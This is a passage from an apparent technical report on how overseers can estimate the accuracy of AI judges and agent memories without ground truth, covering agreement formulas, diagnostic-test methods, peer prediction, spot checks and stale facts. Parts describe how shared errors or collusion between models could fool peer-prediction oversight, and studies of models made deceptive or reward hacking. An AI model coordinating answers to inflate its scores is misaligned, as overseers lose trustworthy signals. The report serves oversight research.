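Once the overseer has the models' accuracies, it can use them to weight the models' answers instead of taking a majority vote. If A accepts a note and the other two reject it, A's answer has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of the note. The other two have a combined ratio of 4 × 2.33, or 9.33, against it, so the evidence is almost evenly balanced even though the vote is two to one.

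The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8, which would make A right only 10% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. Three models with these accuracies would agree exactly as often as the three in the example, so the overseer needs some outside reason to think that the models are better than chance. One known answer can provide strong evidence. All three models are 84 times as likely to be right about a note if their accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 as they are if their accuracies are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

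### When two of the models share errors

Now suppose B and C learned about suppliers from the same outdated web pages. B is still right 80% of the time and C 70%, but they agree on 80% of the notes instead of 62%, because they are both wrong on 15% instead of 6%. Their agreement with A hasn't changed. The table applies the formula to this case and to two milder ones.

| B and C agree | Correlation of their errors | Estimated accuracy of A (really 0.9) | Estimated accuracy of B (really 0.8) | Estimated accuracy of C (really 0.7) |
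|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 66% | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| 70% | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 80% | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.82 |

In the bottom row, the formula rates the best model as the worst. An overseer who trusted those figures, and had no prior opinion about a note, would be 98% confident that B and C were right whenever they outvoted A, but they would be right only about a third of the time. A correlation of only 0.11 makes A and B look equally good, and the errors of Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39.

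The overseer couldn't detect the problem from these data, because three accuracies can fit the three agreement rates perfectly. Adding a fourth model, D, could reveal it. Four models have six agreement rates but only four accuracies, so the rates must be consistent with each other if all the errors are independent. Specifically, the result for A and B times the result for C and D must equal the result for A and D times the result for B and C. If D is right 75% of the time, both products should be 0.096. When B and C share errors, the second product rises to 0.24.

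This test fails if all the models share a source of error. Suppose all their information about suppliers comes from one directory, which is right 80% of the time, and they reproduce its entries correctly 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The formula still gives accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but these measure agreement with the directory. The models' real accuracies are 0.74, 0.68 and 0.62.

### Medical tests without a gold standard

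Doctors and vets face a similar problem when they have several tests for a disease but no gold standard, a test accurate enough to settle who has it. They usually describe a test by two numbers, since it may be better at detecting disease than at ruling it out. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of patients without it who test negative. For a model checking notes, sensitivity is the share of true notes it accepts, and specificity is the share of false notes it rejects.

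Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend judging AI judges by a statistic that combines the two, Youden's J:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

If sensitivity and specificity both equal a, J is the edge 2a − 1. A judge with a J of 0 does no better than guessing, and one with a negative J would become useful if the overseer reversed its answers.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests can be enough if doctors give both to everyone in two populations where the disease is not equally common. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, explain this by counting the unknowns:

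- **Two tests in one population:** there are four patterns of results, such as positive then negative. The shares must add up to 1, so they provide three independent numbers. There are five unknowns, namely how common the disease is and two error rates for each test.
- **Two tests in two populations:** there are six independent numbers and six unknowns, because only the share of infected people differs between the populations.
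- **Three tests in one population:** there are eight patterns, which provide seven independent numbers for seven unknowns.

If p is the share of people who are infected, Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity, the probability that both tests are positive is

Se₁ × Se₂ × p + (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)(1 − p)

An overseer could use the same design on notes. Suppose 90% of the notes taken from documents are true, but only 50% of those taken from casual conversations are. One checker accepts 90% of true notes and 20% of false ones, and a stricter checker accepts 80% and 10%. The overseer would see only these results:

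| Notes taken from | Both accept | Only the first checker accepts | Only the stricter checker accepts | Both reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 65% | 18% | 8% | 9% |
| Conversations | 37% | 18% | 8% | 37% |

Only one set of error rates fits these figures, apart from the mirror-image solution in which both checkers are worse than chance. If the two groups had contained the same share of true notes, the rows would have been identical and the second would have added no information. Lewis and Torgerson warn that the method can also perform very poorly when the shares are similar.

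Vets often have to look for groups whose infection rates differ enough. *Large-scale evaluation of bacteriological-based method and qPCR performance for Brucellosis diagnosis* compares growing the bacteria in a laboratory with detecting their DNA. The researchers divided slaughtered cattle and buffaloes by whether they had antibodies in their blood, which gave four groups with different expected infection rates, and they didn't have to treat either test as correct.

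The method also assumes that the tests are equally accurate in every group and conditionally independent, as *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* sets out. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI checkers. A model might recognise a misread contract but miss a joke that an agent had recorded as fact. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates can depend on the records it reads, so an overseer can't generally measure them on one agent and apply them to another. Lewis and Torgerson note that the accuracy of medical tests also depends on the population.

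Lewis and Torgerson also doubt that tests based on similar biology make independent mistakes. Statisticians can add a term for the dependence between two tests, but each term is another unknown, so they need another test or population to estimate it. They can also start from an expert's opinion of a test's likely accuracy. Lewis and Torgerson insist that these opinions need a strong justification because they can greatly influence the result.

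A checker's error rates alone aren't enough to determine whether a particular note is true. In an example from the tutorial, slightly under 1% of the cattle on a farm have tuberculosis. A blood test detects 90.9% of infected animals and clears 96.5% of healthy ones, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of about 26. But an animal that tests positive has only a 20% chance of being infected, because healthy animals are so much more common. In the same way, if 2% of an agent's notes are false, and a checker rejects 80% of false notes and 10% of true ones, then 86% of the notes it rejects will be true.

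### Estimating answers and accuracy in turn

In 1979 A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a more general method, originally for errors in patients' medical records. It works with any number of sources and with questions that have more than two answers. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) calls it the classical way to estimate how reliable annotators are from repeated, imperfect labels. It alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the error rates:

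1. Take the majority answer to each question as a first guess at the truth.
2. Compare each source with the current estimates of the truth. This gives a table of how often the source gives each answer when each answer is correct. Estimate how common each correct answer is as well.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of every possible answer to each question, giving more weight to sources that seem more accurate.
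4. Return to step 2, counting each possible answer in proportion to its probability, and repeat until the estimates settle.

Comparing the three independent models with their majority vote gives initial accuracy estimates of 0.89, 0.85 and 0.77. The estimates for B and C are too high because each model's own vote counts toward the majority. One round of recalculation lowers the three estimates to 0.88, 0.82 and 0.72, and further rounds slowly bring them toward 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

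The method has the same mirror-image ambiguity as the simple formula. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies the method to AI judges and resolves the ambiguity by choosing the solution that agrees better with the majority vote. This choice is reasonable if most judges are better than chance, which it assumes but does not test.

Like the simple formula, the method assumes conditional independence, and with the 80% agreement between B and C it would settle on the same wrong accuracies. Gorbett and colleagues measured how much this matters in practice. The share of false claims that two models both accept can't exceed the share that the more careful model accepts. The researchers therefore used Dawid and Skene's method to estimate each model's error rate and took the lower rate in each pair as a ceiling on the pair's rate of shared errors. They then used the correct labels to find how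 often the real rate exceeded this ceiling.

| Claims | Pairs of models whose shared errors exceeded the estimated ceiling |
|---|---|
| Simple facts, such as which country a city is in | 9 of 105 |
| Whether a passage answers a question yes or no | 33 of 91 |
| Whether one text implies another | 39 of 105 |
| Whether a film review is positive | 51 of 78 |

These results are for the models' own answers. Truth probes did no better on the film reviews, where they exceeded the ceiling for 51 or 53 of the 78 pairs, depending on the type of probe. The estimates were usually safe for simple facts but failed for most pairs on the reviews, and an overseer without labels could not have told which case applied.

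### Newer models of AI judges

Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, use a hierarchical Bayesian model, which treats the truth of each answer and the error rates of each judge as unknowns and estimates them together. If θ is the probability that an answer is correct, the probability that a judge accepts it is

θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ)(1 − specificity)

The model is much like Hui and Walter's, except that it uses human labels to set θ before taking the automated judges' verdicts into account. An answer that one person marked correct starts at θ = 0.75, and one that two people marked correct starts at 0.83. These labels let the model estimate the judges' error rates without relying only on how the judges agree with each other. Keeping θ below 1 allows for human error.

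Ilia and Aziz needed these estimates to study how judges' mistakes affect comparisons of uncertainty measures such as semantic entropy. They ranked seven measures by how well each predicted which answers were correct, according first to people and then to automated judges. In one test, the measure ranked best by human verdicts had an average rank of 1.5 with good automated judges and 6.3 with bad ones. An overseer who relies on a poor judge could therefore discard the best consistency test. Of 61 earlier papers that used automated judges for this purpose, only 14 had compared the judges with people.

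Other models account for particular kinds of error. *BayesJudge* (2026) includes a term for each AI judge's bias towards answers in a particular position, and shows the judge every pair of answers in both orders. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models dependence between judges directly. This can stop an overseer from counting the same evidence several times, but it requires assumptions about the form of that dependence.

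### Error common to every judge

Afrin and Shihab prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) that no statistical method can use judges' scores alone to find the error they all share, unless it makes additional assumptions. Suppose three judges give a summary 7, 8 and 6 out of 10. These scores could come from a real quality of 7 with errors of 0, +1 and −1, or from a real quality of 5 with errors of +2, +3 and +1.

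The general proof is almost as short. In simplified form, judge j's score is the real quality q plus an error eⱼ. For any amount h, which may differ from one answer to the next,

q + eⱼ = (q + h) + (eⱼ − h)

Suppose each judge's score is the true quality plus that judge's error. Adding h to the quality and subtracting h from every judge's error leaves every score unchanged, so an overseer cannot tell from the scores alone whether the judges share an error. The simple three-model formula avoids this problem only by assuming no shared error.

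The alternative is to compare the judges with an external anchor, a separate measurement of quality. If the anchor is noisy, its mistakes appear in every judge's apparent error, and the overseer can't distinguish them from mistakes the judges share. Afrin and Shihab show that two anchors can solve this if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. The overseer calculates the judges' errors relative to each anchor, then measures how the two sets of results vary together, so the anchors' noise cancels out on average. In simulations, this method estimated the variance of the judges' average error to within 0.002 of its true value, 0.625.

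The method worked less well with real anchors. When Afrin and Shihab used two AI models from different families as anchors, the models' scores correlated at 0.42 on school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions. Two anchors that disagree this much can't both be good measures of quality. In another test, with 80 pairs of maths answers, the method's upper limit on error was too high to be useful, and they estimate that a precise limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

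Combining judges still helped a little. A weak model gave 32 answers to each maths problem, and judges chose among them. Averaging five judges' scores led to a correct choice 10% of the time, about three percentage points more often than using a single judge. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was clearly better than the plain average.

### Peer prediction

The methods so far treat the sources' answers as given. Peer prediction instead tries to give sources a reason to answer honestly, by scoring each report on how well it helps to predict other reports. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply this idea to language models. Several participants answer a question, and one or more other models, called experts, try to predict their answers. An expert can be much weaker than the participants. Each participant is scored as follows:

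1. The expert estimates the probability that participant t will give the answer it gave, Aₜ.
2. The expert reads the answer of participant s, Aₛ, and estimates that probability again.
3. Participant s earns log P(Aₜ | Aₛ) − log P(Aₜ).
4. The process repeats for every combination of participants and experts, and the results for s are added up.

Suppose an expert gives a 20% probability to model B answering that a supplier is in Rotterdam, then raises it to 60% after reading model A's answer. If B does give that answer, A scores ln(0.60 / 0.20), or 1.10. If A's answer had instead lowered the probability to 10%, A would have scored −0.69. The expert scores the logarithm of each of its two estimates, so it does best on average by reporting the probabilities it actually holds.

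The guarantee, which builds on earlier work in game theory, is that honest answers are an equilibrium. If everyone else is honest, no participant can expect to gain by lying. No other equilibrium gives higher rewards on average. This version assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about which answers tend to go together. Qiu and colleagues prove that the result still holds approximately when those beliefs differ, if enough participants and experts are drawn from the same varied population.

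In the main training experiment, the researchers first made Llama 3.1 8B deceptive by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer those with high peer prediction scores to those with low ones. The questions came from a collection of about 37,000 in 85 subjects, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results. The second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the only expert was a model with 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth the size of Llama. Training on an ordinary AI judge's verdicts worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

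The researchers also tested whether the scores could separate honest participants from copies of the same model told to deceive. Ordinary judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked better as the size gap grew, and still worked when the participants were over 100 times as large as the expert. Adding participants or experts also helped. The method took roughly two to three times as much computing as an ordinary judge. Its scores rank participants but don't measure how often each one is right.

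These results are impressive for such weak experts, but the deceptive models were following a prompt, not working together. The guarantee also concerns honesty, so a model that honestly repeats an outdated address still meets its standard. Shared mistakes can even raise a model's score. The table shows the average score, in bits, that models A, B and C would each earn from predicting the other two if half the notes were true and the expert knew how often each pair agreed.

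| Model | Real accuracy | Score if errors are independent | Score if B and C agree 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.35 |

The scores rank the models correctly when the models' errors are independent, but they rank the most accurate model last when B and C share errors, even though all three models are honest.

Collusion could have a larger effect. If B and C agreed to give identical answers, each would predict the other perfectly, whether or not the answers were true. The theorems cover only a participant who deceives alone, and Qiu and colleagues describe collusion as a challenging problem that needs further research. An overseer would need separate evidence that the models had not coordinated, because coordination could raise their scores.

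## Acting on beliefs that can be checked only in part

Models that share a mistake or coordinate their answers can defeat any method that relies only on those answers, so an overseer needs some outside facts. Most memories still contain a few claims that can be checked against such facts. The overseer can check these claims, use the results to judge how far to trust the others, and then decide which of those others are reliable enough to act on.

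### Sorting claims by remaining contact with the facts

Stored claims differ in what a checker can still compare them with. These four come from the supplier's file, after the company has deleted the contract:

| What remains | Example | How a check could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A way to work the claim out again | "We pay this supplier €54,000 a year", from a monthly fee of €4,500 | The arithmetic is right but the fee is wrong |
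| Traces of the fact | "The monthly fee is €4,500", which bank statements can confirm | The payments include some other charge |
| Something soon to be observed | "The fee goes up by 3% in May", which the May invoice will test | The invoice arrives after the decision |
| Nothing | "The late director chose this supplier for its speed", a reason nobody else heard or wrote down | No check is possible |

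A claim's place in the table can change. "The contract ends on 30 June" belongs in the second row while the supplier still has its signed copy. If that copy is lost too, the claim becomes a prediction, which can be checked by seeing whether the supplier is still working in July, but by then it will be too late to decide about renewal.

Ding and colleagues rank the signals that can settle a research claim in a similar order. Formal proof checkers come first, followed by running code and physical experiments, with a model's own opinion near the bottom. They cite work on ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, which found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it graded its own work. Physical evidence can also mislead. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, made dozens of inorganic compounds, but critics later questioned how it had identified them.

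A machine-checked proof is the strongest example of the first row, since anyone can rerun the checker. But someone still has to read the formal statement and confirm that it means what people think it means.

### What sixty spot checks can establish

Suppose an overseer picks 60 notes at random from those whose sources survive, compares each with its source, and finds no errors. If 5% of such notes were wrong, the chance of 60 clean checks would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.046. The overseer can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 5%. After n clean checks, the limit is

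1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n. Twenty clean checks give a limit of 14%, and it takes about 300 to bring it down to 1%. A single error among the 60 would raise the limit from 4.9% to 7.7%.

The limit applies to notes that somebody could check. It extends to the other notes only if they resemble the ones in the sample, and there is good reason to doubt that they do when a company deletes its oldest and most amended contracts first. Nobody can directly test whether the two groups are alike, but an overseer can look for signs that they differ.

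The simplest method is to compare the two groups on features that don't depend on whether the notes are true, such as their age, subject and type of source. Suppose only 10 of the 60 notes in the sample concern amended contracts, while most of the uncheckable notes do. Ten clean checks give a limit of 26%, so the overseer should use that figure for amended contracts.

An overseer can also check whether errors become more common as sources become harder to find. If 2% of the notes whose sources were found immediately were wrong, and 8% of the notes whose sources took an hour to find were wrong, the error rate among notes with no source is probably above 8%.

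Better still, the company can check a random sample of notes just before it deletes their sources. The sample comes from the notes that are about to become uncheckable, so the company doesn't have to assume that they resemble the notes it can still check. This can't help with notes whose contracts are already gone.

### Whether a judge can stand in for true answers

Sixty comparisons take time, and an AI judge could assess thousands of notes cheaply. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how many true answers such a judge can save. They studied methods that use a few true labels to correct the judge's bias:

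estimated accuracy = average verdict on the unlabelled notes + average of (truth − verdict) on the labelled notes

Verdicts count as 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The second term removes any tendency to be too generous or too harsh, and a weighted version of the formula never does worse than using the labels alone. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, then even with unlimited verdicts, the labels are worth at most

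1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their number. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can beat this without further assumptions about the judge or the questions. They also prove that ρ² is at most ½ when the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the judged model is right (and at least half the time). Such a judge can therefore at most double the value of the labels, so 60 spot checks become worth at most 120.

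Suppose 90% of an agent's notes are true, and each of three judges is right about 90% of the notes it checks.

| Judge | True notes accepted | False notes accepted | 60 labels are worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 60 |
| Makes both kinds of mistake | 94% | 46% | 76 |
| Rejects every false note | 89% | 0% | 108 |

Out of 100 notes, the judge in the bottom row rejects 10 false ones and 10 true ones. It makes as many mistakes as the agent did, so half of its rejections are wrong even with the best possible pattern of mistakes. A high rate of agreement isn't enough, since the judge in the top row agrees with the truth 90% of the time without distinguishing true notes from false ones.

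In tests on a large multiple-choice exam and on comparisons of chatbot replies, using a model as judge often cut the number of labels needed by well under a factor of two. With yes-or-no verdicts, the reduction exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of the time judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. The limit is higher for better judges, up to a factor of four for one that makes half as many mistakes as the model it judges. Some claims are also much easier to check than to produce.

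Without any labels, a judge can rank models in exactly the reverse of their true order. Dorner and colleagues prove that this happens when the models answer yes-or-no questions and each is right whenever the judge is right, as well as on some questions that the judge gets wrong. The ranking is reversed because the judge marks every correct answer that differs from its own as an error.

Later papers look more closely at how to correct a judge's errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's rates of true and false positives into the estimate. If an overseer has reliable limits on those rates from another source, they have information that the theorem doesn't allow for. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction may work better for some models than for others. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that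 removing a judge's preference for long answers helps only if longer answers aren't better. On one set of summaries, length had a correlation of 0.79 with human scores, and the correction made the best summaries harder to find.

The theorem concerns a model's average accuracy, so it implies nothing about whether a particular note is true. It also assumes that the labelled notes are a random sample of the notes in question. A judge therefore gives no protection if the uncheckable notes are worse than the checkable ones.

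### Age as evidence

Spot checks against old documents show whether the agent recorded their contents correctly, but the facts may have changed since. If a fact has a constant 2% chance of changing each month, the probability that it has stayed the same for a year is 0.98¹², or about 0.78.

| Monthly chance of change | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
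| 2% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

These figures are for a note that was right to begin with. If the chance of that was 95%, the 0.78 falls to about 0.75.

Hearing nothing about a change can also be evidence that a fact still holds. If the agent would learn of 80% of changes, a year of silence is five times as likely when the fact still holds as when it has changed, which raises the probability that it holds from 0.78 to 0.95. Silence is not evidence if nobody would have told the agent about a change, as with Alice's lost role in Kwon's tests.

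An overseer can estimate the monthly rate from surviving records, for instance by counting how many contracts the company amended in a typical year. A constant rate is a simplification, since companies tend to change contracts at year-end or when a renewal is due. Lam and colleagues adopt a more flexible formula for a memory's weight:

weight = exp(−(t / η)^κ)

η sets how quickly the weight falls. The rate of decline is constant if κ is 1 and increases with time if κ is above 1. With κ = 1 and η = 49.5 months, the formula gives the same 0.78 after a year.

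The weight depends on t, the time since the agent last successfully retrieved the memory. An agent that reads "contract ends 30 June" every week would keep the note's weight close to 1 for years, even if nobody ever confirmed the date. That may be sensible for deciding which notes are worth storing, but for deciding which to believe, t should be the time since someone last compared the note with evidence.

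### Whether agents notice that a memory is out of date

Sometimes the agent does receive news of a change, but only indirectly. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built 400 such cases. In one, a user says that they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions having broken a leg. Nobody says that the cycling has stopped. In half of the cases, both remarks concern the same fact, such as where the user lives. In the other half, a change in one fact undermines another, as the broken leg does. The researchers buried the remarks in up to 150,000 tokens of other conversation and asked three kinds of question:

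- **Direct:** does the user still cycle to work?
- **Loaded:** since the user cycles every day, can you plan their bike maintenance?
- **Practical:** can you suggest a commute for this week?

The first figure in each pair below is for changes to the same fact, and the second is for knock-on changes.

| System | Direct | Loaded | Practical | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
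| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| Mem0 | 17% / 3.5% | 1% / 0% | 22% / 6.5% | 8.3% |
| CUPMem | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

Gemini, the best of the existing systems, usually recognised that a fact was out of date when asked about it, but accepted most questions that assumed the old fact was still true. An overseer who asks "Does the contract still end on 30 June?" may therefore get a better answer than a colleague who says "Since the contract ends on 30 June, draft the farewell letter."

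Finding the newer evidence wasn't enough either. LightMem, a memory product, retrieved it for 77.5% of the loaded questions but failed on 99% of the questions where it did so.

CUPMem is the researchers' own prototype. When new information arrives, it looks for older memories that might be affected and marks each as active or stale. If the old value is no longer safe to use and no new one is settled, it marks the fact "unknown-current". CUPMem runs on GPT-4o mini, an old and small model that scored 8.7% without it, so the design made a large difference. But it did worse than Gemini on practical questions. Every case in the test contained a change, so the scores don't measure how often a system would wrongly discard a memory that was still true. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) describes a later method that repairs draft answers. This method raised a score on the same test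 from 0.686 to 0.736 but gained nothing on a harder set of cases.

Dates can help software find the current version of a fact, depending on how it uses them. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) stored successive versions of real facts, such as which team a cyclist rides for, and searched for the current one. Ordinary similarity search put an outdated version first for 53% of the 468 facts, because old and new versions match the question about equally well. Sorting the two closest matches by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time. But the models could still read the old version, and one of the two tested answered less accurately with the sorted results than with the unsorted ones.

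Leaving outdated material in view can make answers worse. In *Fortunate Recall* (2026), answers passed 75.8% of the time when the retrieved notes were clean and 6.0% when they included harmful outdated ones. A system that lets such notes through 27% of the time would therefore pass about 57% of the time, compared with 70% for one that does so 8% of the time.

A stored note with a false date can mislead a model more than one with no date. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave small Qwen3 models an outdated note alongside a current, authoritative entry. The 8-billion-parameter model ignored the note when nothing made it look recent. When the note had a later date than the current entry and looked more plausible in other ways, the model followed it in up to 100% of cases. Even a date one day later made the model follow the note much more often. Accurate labels for source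 and date raised the same model's accuracy from 41% to 95%, and removing the outdated note raised it to 100%. So the software should record dates itself, where the agent can't edit them, and it should not date a note by when it was last rewritten, because that makes an old fact look new.

### A belief that was false all along

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a different kind of old belief, because the fact in question never changed. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of simple logical conditions on n yes-or-no variables can all hold at once. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi hypothesized that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) time. Computer scientists widely believed this and used it to argue that many other problems are hard.

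Lance Fortnow discussed a stronger version in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. He wrote that nobody could be completely confident of it, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it soon.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes both versions. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives its running time, which is 2 raised to a multiple of

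n × log log n / √(log n)

apart from a factor that grows much more slowly. The quantity multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c. A proof in the checking language Lean accompanied the paper. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which an internal Claude model had found and which also has a Lean proof.

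A model whose training ended before that date learned from 27 years of papers that treated the hypothesis as open and probably true. It would presumably give the same answer every time, with a coherent explanation, and other models of the same age would give that answer too, so none of these checks would reveal the error. The model's training date would at least show that the answer might be outdated, and a search for recent news would settle the question.

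The past record would have been a poor guide to that risk because the arrival of AI systems that prove theorems changed the odds. Nobody had refuted the hypothesis in 27 years, which suggests a very low monthly chance of refutation. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow wrote that he had given up predicting what AI would prove next.

The belief needs to be corrected with care, because the correction affects the conclusions that depended on it in different ways. One such conclusion was that finding k mutually connected points in a network of n points takes time that grows roughly as n to a multiple of k. The proof no longer holds, but the result may still be true, so an agent that records what its beliefs depend on should mark it as unproved instead of false. The algorithm also doesn't speed up every hard problem. The best methods for the travelling salesman problem still take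 roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities.

Practical advice barely changes. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow expects that the algorithm will never beat the method that existing solvers use. A scheduling agent that still believes the hypothesis would therefore choose the same software as one that doesn't, but an agent that still believes it while writing a survey of complexity theory would make a serious mistake. A proof checker can't check whether the Lean statement expresses the intended result. Szeider read the statement and confirmed that it does, with a slightly weaker bound.

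### When to act

Whether a belief is reliable enough depends on what the agent would do with it. If acting on a true belief brings a gain and acting on a false one brings a loss, both measured against doing nothing, then acting is worthwhile when p × gain is greater than (1 − p) × loss. That happens when

p > loss / (gain + loss)

Suppose a year-old note gives 30 June as a contract's end date. The date was right when the agent wrote it, such dates have a 2% chance of changing each month, and the agent wouldn't have heard of a change. The probability that the date still holds is therefore about 0.98^12, or 0.78. The agent could sign with a new supplier from 1 July, which saves €1,000 if the date holds but costs €9,000 if it doesn't, because the company would have to pay two suppliers. The threshold for signing is 9,000 / 10,000 = 0.9, so the note isn't reliable enough. It would be reliable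 enough for a calendar reminder, where a wrong date does about as much harm as a correct one does good and the threshold is therefore about 0.5.

Besides signing, the agent could hedge with a short agreement that is easy to cancel, which saves €600 if the date is right and costs €1,500 if it is wrong. It could also leave things as they are, or pay €200 to get the supplier's signed copy out of storage and sign only if the copy confirms the date.

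| Option | If the date holds | If it has changed | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign with the new supplier | +€1,000 | −€9,000 | −€1,153 |
| Hedge with a short agreement | +€600 | −€1,500 | +€148 |
| Abstain | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Pay for the copy, then decide | +€800 | −€200 | +€585 |

The agent's best option here is to pay for the copy. If it can't, it should hedge. The option to hedge makes signing harder to justify. Signing gains €400 more than hedging if the date holds and loses €7,500 more if it doesn't, so signing is better only when the probability that the date holds is above 7,500 / 7,900, or 0.949. Hedging is better than abstaining when that probability is above 0.714.

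The same figures show how much a check is worth. The table compares the signed copy with two weaker checks, using the pass rates from the earlier calendar reminder and supplier's invoice examples.

| Check | True dates that pass | False dates that pass | Probability after a pass | Most it is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own calendar reminder | 95% | 90% | 0.794 | €9 |
| The supplier's latest invoice | 95% | 20% | 0.945 | €235 |
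| The signed copy | 100% | 0% | 1 | €637 |

Checking the reminder barely helps, because the agent would hedge after a pass, just as it would without checking. The check changes the agent's action only in the occasional case where it fails. The probability would then fall to about 0.65, below the 0.714 needed for hedging, so the agent would abstain. Checking the invoice helps much more, although the agent should still hedge after a pass.

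These calculations depend on a monthly rate that the overseer can only estimate. If the true rate is between 1% and 3%, the probability after a year is between 0.89 and 0.69. Rather than sign, the agent should hedge at one end of that range and abstain at the other, though at both ends it would do better to pay for the copy. The table also assigns no loss to abstaining, but if the contract really ends on 30 June and the agent does nothing, the company may have no supplier in July. An agent that escalates every doubtful note, as Kwon's agents did until they had a second source, passes that risk to whoever has to decide instead.
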